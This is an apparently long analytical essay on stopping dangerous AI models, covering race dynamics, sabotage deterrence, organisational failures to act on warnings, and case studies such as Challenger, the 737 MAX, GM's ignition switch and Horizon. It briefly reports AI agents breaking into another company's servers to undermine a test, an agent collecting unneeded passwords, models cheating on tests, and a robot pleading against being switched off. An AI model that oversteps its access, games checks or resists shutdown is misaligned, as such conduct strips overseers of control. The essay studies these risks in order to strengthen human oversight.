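Days later the government also rejected a broader measure, telling more than 70 MPs and peers that a ban on superintelligence was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). An international agreement would answer the objection about other countries, but any country that signed one would still need a way to stop systems on its own territory.

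### The United States and China

American opponents of a pause often argue that it would let China take the lead. Amodei shares part of this worry. According to Semafor, he wrote in a January 2026 essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. A democracy can do both only if it has a comfortable lead or if its rival slows down too.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between states, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. It disputes these payoffs, arguing that racing makes a catastrophe more likely because it leaves less time for caution, and that the prize for winning may be smaller than supporters of racing believe. It adds that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise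 argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The disagreement is largely about how bad it would be to come second. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as losing control of AI will accept a high risk of losing control in order to win, but someone who thinks neither country could control a superintelligence sees nothing to gain from winning. Chinese leaders face the same choice, and they have their own reasons to fear both an American victory and an AI that doesn't obey them.

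Even if both governments wanted to stop, each would need to check that the other had stopped. Nolan reports that some experts suggest a deal like those for nuclear arms control. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

Inspectors could probably verify a halt to the largest training runs more easily than the shutdown of a particular model. A large training site uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide, but a trained model needs far fewer chips, and a government could keep a copy of its weights on ordinary storage. Inspectors might confirm that a data centre was switched off without being able to show that no copy was running elsewhere. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, detection would be slow, so each country would have to rely more on trust.

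### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed relying on threats instead. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's project if the rival seems close to dominating the world with AI or losing control of it. The saboteur could start with espionage and covert cyberattacks and, at the extreme, bomb data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every state expects such an attack, none should try to race ahead.

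The threat of sabotage makes running alone less attractive. If the players in the first table were states, each would get 70 by running while the other stopped. Suppose successful sabotage would cut this to 10. Stopping is worth 40, so the threat would deter a state only if sabotage had more than a 50 percent chance of success.

Critics doubt that the threat would be reliable enough. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), question the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warn that the approach could be destabilising. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after a visible attack, whereas here a state would have to strike first, on uncertain intelligence about what a rival's software might soon be able to do. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI argues that the proposal needs changes before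 it would meet the conditions for deterrence, and in particular that states need red lines they can observe early enough to act on.

Sabotage also destroys machines more easily than knowledge. The target could restore its model from a copy and run it at a better-protected site. A government that feared an attack might also hide its projects, making any agreement to stop harder to verify. The threat of sabotage might still help persuade states to negotiate, but it seems a poor way to deal with a single faulty model, since the country that owns the model can switch it off far more safely than a foreign air force could destroy it.

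### Reasons to stop even if rivals don't

A rogue system may endanger its owner first, because it runs on the owner's machines, often with access to the owner's code and passwords. If a disaster in the two-developer game hurt only the company whose model caused it, each developer should stop once the risk from its own model passed 5 percent, whatever the other did. The threshold was 8 percent when the developers shared the loss. The point is even stronger for states, because a government gains nothing from winning a race to build an AI it can't control.

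The Hugging Face attack only partly supports this. OpenAI's agents tried to undermine OpenAI's own test, but the servers they broke into belonged to another company. OpenAI later faced investigations and damage to its reputation. Danger to the owner is a good reason to stop only if the owner recognises it in time.

A developer with a lead can also use some of it to pause. If it is six months ahead and stops for two, it is still four months ahead. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead depends on this reasoning. But companies keep their best models secret, so a leader may not know how large its lead is. The reasoning also doesn't apply to a developer in second place. Mowshowitz does not expect that people will often be willing to fully "burn the lead".

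A developer that shuts down its model may lose customers faster than it loses its technical lead. Few of the applications in Kim's study switched to another company's model when theirs was retired, but a developer that had to stop without a newer model ready would probably lose more of its customers.

Most arguments about rivals concern a halt to all frontier development, which is a much bigger step than withdrawing one faulty model. A developer that withdraws a model can offer customers an older one and keep working on its successor. In the first table, the risk was 2 percent with one model running and 3 percent with both. Suppose a good fallback let a developer that stopped alone earn $45 billion instead of $10 billion, while its rival earned $55 billion, and each earned $48 billion if both stopped. After expected losses, a developer whose rival kept running would get $25 billion by stopping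 and $20 billion by running. If its rival stopped, it would get $48 billion by stopping and $35 billion by running. It should therefore stop in either case, so the developers no longer face a prisoner's dilemma.

Developers took limited steps in the summer of 2026 without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI deactivated the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack and delayed the release of another model, Astra, while Anthropic stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems. None of these steps required a company to withdraw its main product. Withdrawing it would be harder if the fallback had the same fault, because the developer would have nothing safe to offer while its rivals carried on.

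## Who may give the order, and why people hesitate

Even at a developer that would gain by stopping its model, the employee who first sees the danger rarely has the authority to order a stop. Suppose an engineer on night duty notices that an agent is collecting passwords it doesn't need. The engineer can cancel one customer's access and a manager can switch off a feature, but only the chief executive can withdraw the model. As the problem is reported up the chain, each account is usually shorter and calmer than the last.

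### Where a warning gets stuck

The engineer may have no authority to stop the agent and may fail to persuade anyone who has it. The chief executive has the authority but may have heard only about "some unusual account activity". Teams may also ignore a warning because each thinks another is responsible. The security team may think that a misbehaving model is the safety team's problem, while the safety team thinks that stolen passwords are the security team's. If the model runs on another company's machines, each company may expect the other to act.

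People who have both the authority and the information may still hesitate, because it is easier to blame somebody for a needless stop than for a missed one. Suppose ordering a stop does 10 points of damage to an engineer's career, while being found responsible for failing to stop a disaster does 100 points, but only one such failure in five is traced to the person responsible. The engineer loses the 10 points even when the system really was dangerous, because nobody sees the disaster that the stop prevented. If the engineer leaves the system running, the expected damage to their career is 20 points times the probability of disaster. An engineer who cared only about their career would therefore wait until disaster was more than 50 percent likely, whereas society's threshold for stopping in the earlier example was 0.625 percent.

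Most engineers also care about other people, so their real thresholds are probably much lower. The company can lower the threshold too. If it cut the penalty for a needless stop to 1 point, even the selfish engineer would stop the system at a 5 percent risk.

### The eve of the Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's boosters, used rubber O-rings to seal the joints between their sections, and a seal failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from the people who had argued about those seals the night before. NASA's approval process had four levels, and the warning got past only the lowest:

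| Level | Who | What they knew that night |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Thiokol, the contractor | Its engineers opposed a launch in the cold |
| III | Project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | They heard the engineers' case and disputed it |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager | Nothing of the engineers' objection |
| I | Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight | Nothing of the engineers' objection |

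The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, when the seals were at 53°F, hot gas had leaked past some of them. Thiokol's engineers feared that colder rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F.

George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, disputed the reasoning. The evidence did have gaps, since gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F and the engineer Roger Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when asked. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until a senior vice-president told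 Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation.

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He realised only days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly had felt the same pressure. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held.

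The switch in the burden of proof probably decided the outcome. If the engineers had thought there was a 10 percent chance of disaster, nobody could have proved either that the shuttle would explode or that it wouldn't. When the evidence is this uncertain, whichever side has to prove its case will lose. An engineer who suspects that a model is misaligned is in the same position if the company's rule is to keep running the model until somebody proves it is dangerous.

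Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, confirmed that he decided not to take the matter to Level II. His deputy had recommended telling Aldrich that afternoon. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top managers would have launched if they had known all the facts. That may be right, but the Commission made this judgement after seven people had died. Marshall's managers still wanted to launch after hearing the engineers' case in detail.

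### How people get used to a fault

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), based on NASA's records and on interviews, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Over several years, boosters had come back with damaged seals. Engineers and managers examined the damage, found reasons to think it was tolerable and approved the next flight. When that flight also landed safely, they came to expect damage that had once alarmed them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

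The official record fits this account. In July 1985, after finding damage to a backup seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. The Presidential Commission found that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

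Six safe flights were much weaker evidence than they must have seemed. Even if each flight had carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, the chance of six safe flights in a row would have been about 74 percent (0.95⁶). The flights were also little guide to how the seals would behave at 26°F.

Accepting a fault is sometimes reasonable, because people learn that some alarming signs are harmless. One useful check is whether they can explain the cause and say in advance how much damage would worry them. On the eve of the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had a limit of this kind, a minimum temperature of 53°F, but their managers abandoned it within hours. AI developers could also gradually lower their standards if every model they test cheats a little and nothing terrible follows.

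### Staying with a failing decision

Normalisation changes how dangerous a fault looks. People may also persist with a decision they can see is failing, particularly if they made it themselves, which is called escalation of commitment. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw tested this by asking about 240 people to imagine running a company's finances. Some chose which of two product lines would receive $10 million for development, while others read that somebody else had chosen. Staw then told them how both lines had performed over the next five years and gave them another $20 million to divide. People put far more into a failing line if they had picked it themselves.

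Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found no sign of escalation. Participants gave more money to the successful product regardless of who had made the first choice. But the researchers left out a step in which Staw's participants had to justify their first choice in writing, and defending a decision might be part of what makes people stick to it. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists this failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. The effect is probably real in some settings, but it is too unreliable to predict what any particular executive would do.

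Executives might also persist because other people admire persistence. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated decision-makers who kept investing in a project as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. An executive may therefore be right to expect admiration for keeping an expensive model running, even if they have misjudged the model.

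Managers' past mistakes can also affect their decisions. In two experiments with managers of new products, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that the effect on later persistence with failing projects differed depending on whether a manager had previously continued a bad project or abandoned a good one. A manager who once withdrew a model over a false alarm may respond differently to the next warning because of it.

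### Pilots who may abandon a landing

Airline pilots have most of what the engineers at Thiokol lacked. They are trained to go around, which means breaking off a landing, climbing away and trying again, and they have the authority to do it. Company rules also generally require a go-around if the approach is unstable below a set height, for example because the aircraft is too fast or descending too steeply.

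Crews rarely abandon unstable approaches, although their companies' rules require it. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, puts the share of unstable approaches that end in a go-around at about 3 percent. Airlines that track their own rates privately reported 3 to 5 percent, apart from a couple that said they were close to 100 percent. Between 3.5 and 4 percent of all approaches are unstable, so in every 100,000 approaches the rules require crews to abandon at least 3,500, but they abandon only about 100 to 200.

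Fear of punishment doesn't explain why pilots continue unstable approaches instead of going around. In a survey of 2,340 pilots, only 3 to 7 percent said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while 43 to 50 percent said it reprimanded them for flying unstable approaches. Pilots also said company pressure to land had hardly influenced them.

A better explanation is that the approach didn't feel dangerous. The researchers asked pilots who had experienced both outcomes to recall one or the other, chosen at random. Pilots recalling a go-around rated how risky and unmanageable the situation had seemed at 4.2 on average on a six-point scale, compared with 2.4 for those recalling a landing. Hindsight may explain some of this gap, and some of the abandoned approaches really were worse, with more wind shear and poorer visibility. Prompting also mattered. About 56 percent of the pilots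 recalling a go-around remembered somebody prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13 percent of those recalling a landing.

Ignoring the rule is sometimes reasonable. Go-arounds have their own dangers, and crews reported that about one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. Many pilots thought the criteria unrealistic, and Blajev and Curtis agreed that the existing guidance might encourage go-arounds when the risk of landing was very low. But if pilots ignore the rule nearly every time, it can't help them pick out the approaches that will end in a crash. The report estimates that a decision to go around could prevent about half of all accidents, though it notes that the underlying studies are somewhat subjective.

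Most of the managers who could have fixed this didn't know about it. Of the 128 who answered a separate survey, only 34 estimated the industry's compliance rate, and their average guess was 20 percent. About a third of the managers saw their own company's rate as a serious risk, but those managers tended to have less power to change the policy. Most of the managers invited didn't complete the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in the problem than the rest.

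### Toyota's cord

Outside aviation, many employers give workers stop-work authority, the right to halt a job they think is unsafe without asking a manager first. The pilots' record gives reason to doubt that this right achieves much by itself, especially where stopping is rare and disruptive.

Toyota made stopping the assembly line routine. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, which lights a signal and summons a team leader. The line keeps moving unless the leader can't solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point. Many pulls therefore never stop production, and the stops that do happen are usually short. On a line that finishes one car a minute, a two-minute stop puts production two cars behind.

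This arrangement reverses the burden of proof that applied in the *Challenger* teleconference. The worker doesn't have to convince anyone that the defect is serious, because the line will stop unless someone with more authority decides it can continue. The worker also gets an answer within a minute or so, which makes it easier to pull the cord next time.

An AI developer could copy Toyota's approach for small stops, such as pausing one agent until a supervisor has looked at it. But if the developer withdrew a frontier model, customers would lose billions of dollars rather than a few minutes' production. Nobody could do that several times a day, so the people responsible for it will never get as much practice as Toyota does.

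### Robots that ask to stay on

All of these people were deciding about machines that couldn't object. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested what happens when the machine does. They had 89 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and analysed the results for 85. The robot chatted and joked with half of the participants and kept to the task with the rest. A voice over a loudspeaker then told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of each group, the robot begged them not to and said it was afraid of the dark.

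Of the 43 people who heard the robot object, 13 left it on, compared with only one of the 42 others. Eight of the 14 who left it on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. People took 10 seconds on average to switch off a robot that objected and 4.7 seconds to switch off one that didn't. They hesitated longest, for about 14 seconds, when the robot had been businesslike before it objected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden outburst clashed with participants' impression of the robot as a machine.

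The objection clearly had an effect, but 70 percent of the people who heard it switched the robot off anyway. The others lost nothing by leaving it on, since the robot wasn't dangerous and the experimenter had offered them a choice. People may behave very differently under instructions. Horstmann and colleagues describe two earlier experiments. In one, every participant obeyed orders to give a robot what they believed were electric shocks of the highest voltage, though many were uncomfortable. In the other, every participant followed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer.

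The study therefore provides very little evidence about institutions. A company would decide as a group, with money and perhaps lives at stake, and the engineer who carried out the order might never talk to the model. The danger is greater if the person with the authority has worked with the model for months and asks for its opinion before deciding. A frontier model could also offer much better arguments than a fear of the dark.

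### What makes people stop sooner

A named person should have the authority to stop each system at any hour, with a deputy for when that person is unavailable. Someone who is responsible for a model's revenue, or who argued for its release, is a poor choice because those roles can affect the decision. Lund was both an engineer and a vice-president, and he changed his answer when his colleagues asked him to think as a vice-president.

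Giving more people the authority makes it more likely that a warning will reach someone who can act on it, but it also produces more false alarms. If 20 people could each withdraw a model, and each had a 1 percent chance of doing so needlessly in any month, at least one of them would do so in about 18 percent of months. A sensible compromise is to let many people order narrow stops that are easy to reverse, such as suspending an agent, and to reserve more disruptive ones for a few.

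Automatic triggers reduce the need for courage. Blajev and Curtis thought that an alarm for unstable approaches could be the single most effective way to improve pilots' decisions, because the crew would no longer have to interpret the situation or challenge a senior colleague. A trigger can also prompt people to think again without making the decision for them. In three experiments, one on investment and two based on poker, people who planned beforehand to stop and deliberate at a critical moment were less likely to stick to a failing course (Doerflinger 2017, *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*).

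Triggers catch only the dangers that somebody anticipated, and people can override them. NASA's launch constraint was a kind of trigger, and it failed because the manager whose project it delayed could waive it. A developer could require a second person, from outside the project, to approve each waiver, and could report every waiver to its senior leaders.

Promising not to punish people for false alarms is not enough, since pilots rarely expect punishment for going around and still don't do it. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable approach that ends in a landing, without punishing the crew. Managers then learn of missed stops even when nothing went wrong. An AI developer could follow up in the same way each time an agent sets off an alarm and staff let it continue. Given Umphres's findings on how observers judge people who stop,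 it would also help if senior managers openly praised reasonable stops that turned out to be unnecessary.

Practice makes stopping less risky as well as more familiar. Go-arounds are risky partly because crews seldom fly them. Likewise, a company that has never withdrawn a model will probably make mistakes the first time. If it regularly moves real customers to a fallback for an hour, it will find out which products break while it can still switch the model back on.

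## Products and systems kept running after the danger was known

Some organisations have left a dangerous product in use for months or years after a warning, whereas the managers who launched *Challenger* had only one evening to weigh theirs. Boeing and its regulator let the 737 MAX airliner keep flying after its first crash, and a second crash followed more than four months later. General Motors (GM) took about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, and Britain's Post Office spent well over a decade prosecuting people with evidence from unreliable accounting software. All could have stopped much earlier, and investigators later worked out in detail who knew what and when.

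### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The model had been carrying passengers for only 17 months. The fullest account of what happened next is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

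Suspicion soon fell on software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushes the aircraft's nose down when a sensor shows the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was wrong on this flight. The software activated more than 20 times as the pilots fought it. They had probably never heard of it, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual with the approval of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

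On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding crews how to respond if the nose kept dropping. The FAA had already decided that the permanent solution was to redesign MCAS, but the directive did not mention the system. The FAA had cut the name from a draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later, after many of them had asked for information.

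On 3 December, FAA staff calculated that with the directive but without a software fix, the 737 MAX could have more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) describes the same analysis as predicting 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody made any improvements after the Lion Air crash. Both versions assume a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents, and asked why the FAA had not grounded the 737 MAX immediately.

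The estimate of 15 crashes covers decades, and the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years and 15 of them crashed, there would be one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 390 aircraft flying from December to July add up to 260 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix would be roughly 3 percent. An official who believed the estimate might still have thought it reasonable to wait rather than ground the aircraft.

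The Lion Air crash should have made officials doubt the estimate, although a single accident is far too few to measure a rate. The fleet had about 240 aircraft at the time. If it had grown steadily from nothing, it had flown only about 170 aircraft-years, and one crash in that time is more than 50 times the estimated rate. At that rate, the FAA should have expected one or two more crashes by July. For the estimate to be right, either the first crash was very bad luck or the directive had to cut the risk about fiftyfold.

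The estimate also depended on an assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly if MCAS malfunctioned. FAA guidance gave pilots four seconds to recognise and react to such a fault. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the episode in at least six internal documents, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the company had reported it to the FAA or to airline customers.

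After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA could have grounded the aircraft in the United States, and Boeing could have stopped delivering it. Instead, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more before the second crash, which brought the fleet to 387. Every delivery made a later grounding more expensive. The aircraft was eventually grounded, and by January 2020 Boeing expected the grounding to cost more than $18 billion.

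Steve Dickson, who later ran the FAA, told Congress that the agency had considered the emergency directive sufficient, according to Aerospace America. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, told the committee's staff that pilots were part of the system and that the FAA relied on them to do certain things. A permanent fix also seemed close. In late November, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that it might take "six weeks-ish".

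The December estimate may never have reached the top of the FAA. A review board in Seattle saw it, but Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details, and the agency would not tell the committee who else had known. In February, Bahrami and other officials described the crash to two congressmen as a "one-off". Boeing and the FAA each reviewed the approval of MCAS, but they were checking whether Boeing had followed the rules, and an aircraft could meet the rules and still be dangerous. Both reviews found gaps in the testing or paperwork but no breach of the regulations.

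On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. Within two days, regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France and several other countries had grounded the 737 MAX. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA still said it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other regulator had given it data to justify one. The next morning, Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths. A part from the wreckage showed that the wing flaps had been up, which is when MCAS can activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

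The foreign regulators apparently had no better data than the FAA on 12 March. They needed less proof to act, and a second crash of a new aircraft within five months was enough.

### General Motors' ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

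GM's specification for the Cobalt switch required a turning force of at least 15 newton-centimetres. In February 2002 an engineer at the supplier, Delphi, reported a force as low as 9.5. The GM engineer responsible, Ray DeGiorgio, called the part "the switch from hell" but approved it for production, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*.

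GM later hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He summarised his findings for the US Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014). The table lists them chronologically, with an added entry for 2009 from the chairman's opening statement in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016).

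| Year | What people at GM knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | The key could slip and stall a moving car | Debated whether any fix was worth its cost |
| 2006 | DeGiorgio knew how to strengthen the switch | He approved a stronger one but kept the old part number |
| 2007 | Airbags were failing to inflate in Cobalt crashes | Investigated without connecting this to the switch |
| 2009 | The failures had something to do with the car's power setting | Continued to investigate |
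| 2011 | There was a pattern, and the switch might be the cause | Let the investigation drift, though outside lawyers warned of punitive damages |
| 2013 | The switch had changed in 2006 | Took another 10 months to recall the Cobalt |

GM took one early, partial measure. In February 2005 it warned dealers about the stalling and said they should advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key chains (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). GM did not send the warning to customers. The following month its engineers presented two "best solutions", neither of which involved improving the switch.

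The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014) reports that a stronger switch would have cost less than a dollar more per car, plus $400,000 to retool the production line, or less than $1.4 million for a million cars. GM had turned down the same changes in 2005 because they were not "an acceptable business case". Recalling the cars already on the road would have cost more, and that cost rose with every car GM sold.

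Valukas attributes the focus on cost to a misunderstanding. The engineers who investigated the stalling didn't realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags, so they treated the fault as a nuisance to customers. In terms of the stopping rule, they compared the cost of a fix with a loss that left out the deaths. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* rejects this explanation as damage control, noting that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls and that GM itself had lost a court case establishing that a loss of power on the road was a safety defect. The objection is strong, because GM had good reason to know that a car that stalls at speed is dangerous even if its airbags work.

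It is hard to say who could have ordered a recall sooner. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as writing that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees", but that the identity of any actual decision-maker was "impenetrable". Committees can discuss a problem for years without any member deciding to leave it alone.

DeGiorgio had left the switch's part number unchanged, which made the investigation much harder. Cars from 2008 onwards had a very different accident record from older ones, but GM's records listed the same switch for both. The confusion lasted until an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took two switches apart and compared them. AI developers could make the same mistake by patching a model without changing its name, since anyone who later compared its behaviour across incidents would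 be treating two different systems as one.

In slides about the possible recall, General Motors (2014) listed 23 allegations that front airbags had failed to inflate. By late February the company had decided to recall the Cobalt, and on 25 February General Motors (2014) told the road safety regulator that it would also recall other models with the same switch.

GM initially counted 13 deaths, Autoblog (2015) reported. The independent compensation fund that GM set up accepted 124 death claims and 275 injury claims, and awarded $594.5 million, according to Gulf Times. The 124 deaths are an imprecise measure of what the switch caused, because the fund's lawyers did no technical evaluations and ignored any possible driver fault, and 61 percent of the eligible claims involved another possible factor, such as drink-driving or not wearing a seatbelt. By the end of 2015 the defect had cost GM more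 than $2 billion, including a $900 million settlement with the Justice Department.

### Horizon and the prosecutions

Horizon is the accounting system used in Post Office branches across the UK. The Post Office began installing it in 1999, and the technology company Fujitsu runs it. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as self-employed agents, had to cover shortfalls in their accounts. If Horizon showed a shortfall that a subpostmaster couldn't explain, the Post Office often treated it as theft or false accounting. In England and Wales, the Post Office brought many of the resulting prosecutions itself.

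A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams estimated that about 1,000 people were convicted using Horizon evidence, and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of shortfalls that did not exist. Many others lost their businesses, homes or savings. Williams concluded that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the software could make errors, but that the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

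As early as autumn 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug in Horizon that had affected the accounts of about 60 branches. Their notes record a worry that news of the bug could damage confidence in the system and affect court cases. Within weeks, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmistress whose defence had questioned Horizon's reliability, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Post Office had not told her lawyers about the bug. One of its lawyers wrote to colleagues that he hoped the verdict would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon.

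In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had known about bugs in the Horizon accounting software and failed to disclose them. Prosecutions based on Horizon largely stopped after that, but the Post Office left the old convictions in place, and the people it had convicted did not learn of Clarke's advice until 2020. It kept defending the software in court until December 2019, when the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He compared the Post Office's position to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds more.

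The Post Office could have prevented most of this harm without shutting Horizon down, by no longer treating its figures as proof of a crime. This would have had little effect on daily business, but it would have raised doubts about every earlier conviction. Each new conviction also increased the compensation and disgrace that would follow from admitting that Horizon was unreliable. By 2013 the Post Office depended on both the software and its claim that the software was reliable. An AI developer that has told courts, customers or regulators that its model is safe could be in a similar position.

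The Post Office's directors could have ended the prosecutions, and so could the government, which owns the Post Office. Fujitsu could have disclosed the bugs. Defendants had much less power, because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence.

### Why the Post Office kept using Horizon

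After Fraser established Horizon's faults, the Post Office still had to decide what to do with the software. Thousands of branches used it for almost every transaction, and no replacement was ready. Switching it off would have closed the counters where many people collect their pensions, pay bills and withdraw cash.

The danger had also become smaller. Fraser found that the version in use since 2017 was much more reliable than the earlier ones. An error could also do far less harm once the Post Office had stopped prosecuting people over shortfalls. But in a 2024 survey for the inquiry, a majority of subpostmasters still reported unexplained discrepancies in recent years.

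The Post Office began building its own replacement for Horizon, but the project ran late and far over budget, and the Post Office decided to look for an outside supplier. Meanwhile it repeatedly extended Fujitsu's contract. Horizon was still in use in 2026, under an extension that runs until March 2027, more than seven years after Fraser's ruling.

Because the Post Office had no fallback, each decision to run Horizon for another year may have been right. The mistake was still having no fallback in 2019, after six years of internal warnings. The Pentagon had several suppliers competing to replace Claude, and the replacement took seven months. The Post Office had one specialised system in thousands of branches and was still waiting for a replacement in 2026.

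### How long it takes to withdraw a medicine

Boeing, GM and the Post Office are famous because they failed so badly, so they say little about how long a stop normally takes. Medicines provide a broader sample. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, databases and the medical literature for prescription medicines withdrawn over side effects. They found 462, nearly all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. For each one they recorded the year it went on sale, the year somebody first reported the harmful reaction and the year a country first withdrew it. The median intervals were:

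| Interval | All 462 medicines | Those launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of harm | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Of the medicines launched after 1960, at least a quarter were withdrawn in one or more countries in the same calendar year as the first report, but another quarter were not withdrawn anywhere until at least eight years after it.

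It is less clear whether regulators and manufacturers have become faster at withdrawing medicines. From 1985 onwards, more than 80 percent of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole sample. But Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent trend towards shorter delays among medicines launched after 1960. The sample may also exaggerate the improvement, because it includes only medicines withdrawn by about 2013 and so misses recently launched ones with very long delays.

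Side effects were found sooner in newer medicines, but the medicines were not withdrawn any faster once the side effects were known. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better monitoring alone will lead to quicker AI shutdowns. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that withdrawals are delayed partly because it is hard to show that the medicine caused the harm.

A six-year gap between a report and a withdrawal does not necessarily mean negligence. The first report may have described one patient who was taking several drugs, and a regulator who withdrew every medicine after one such report would remove many useful ones. Even at the time of withdrawal, the best evidence in 71 percent of cases came from case reports or similar studies rather than trials or large follow-up studies. Doctors can also use a medicine more safely once they know its risks, so regulators often try a warning label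 or a restriction first.

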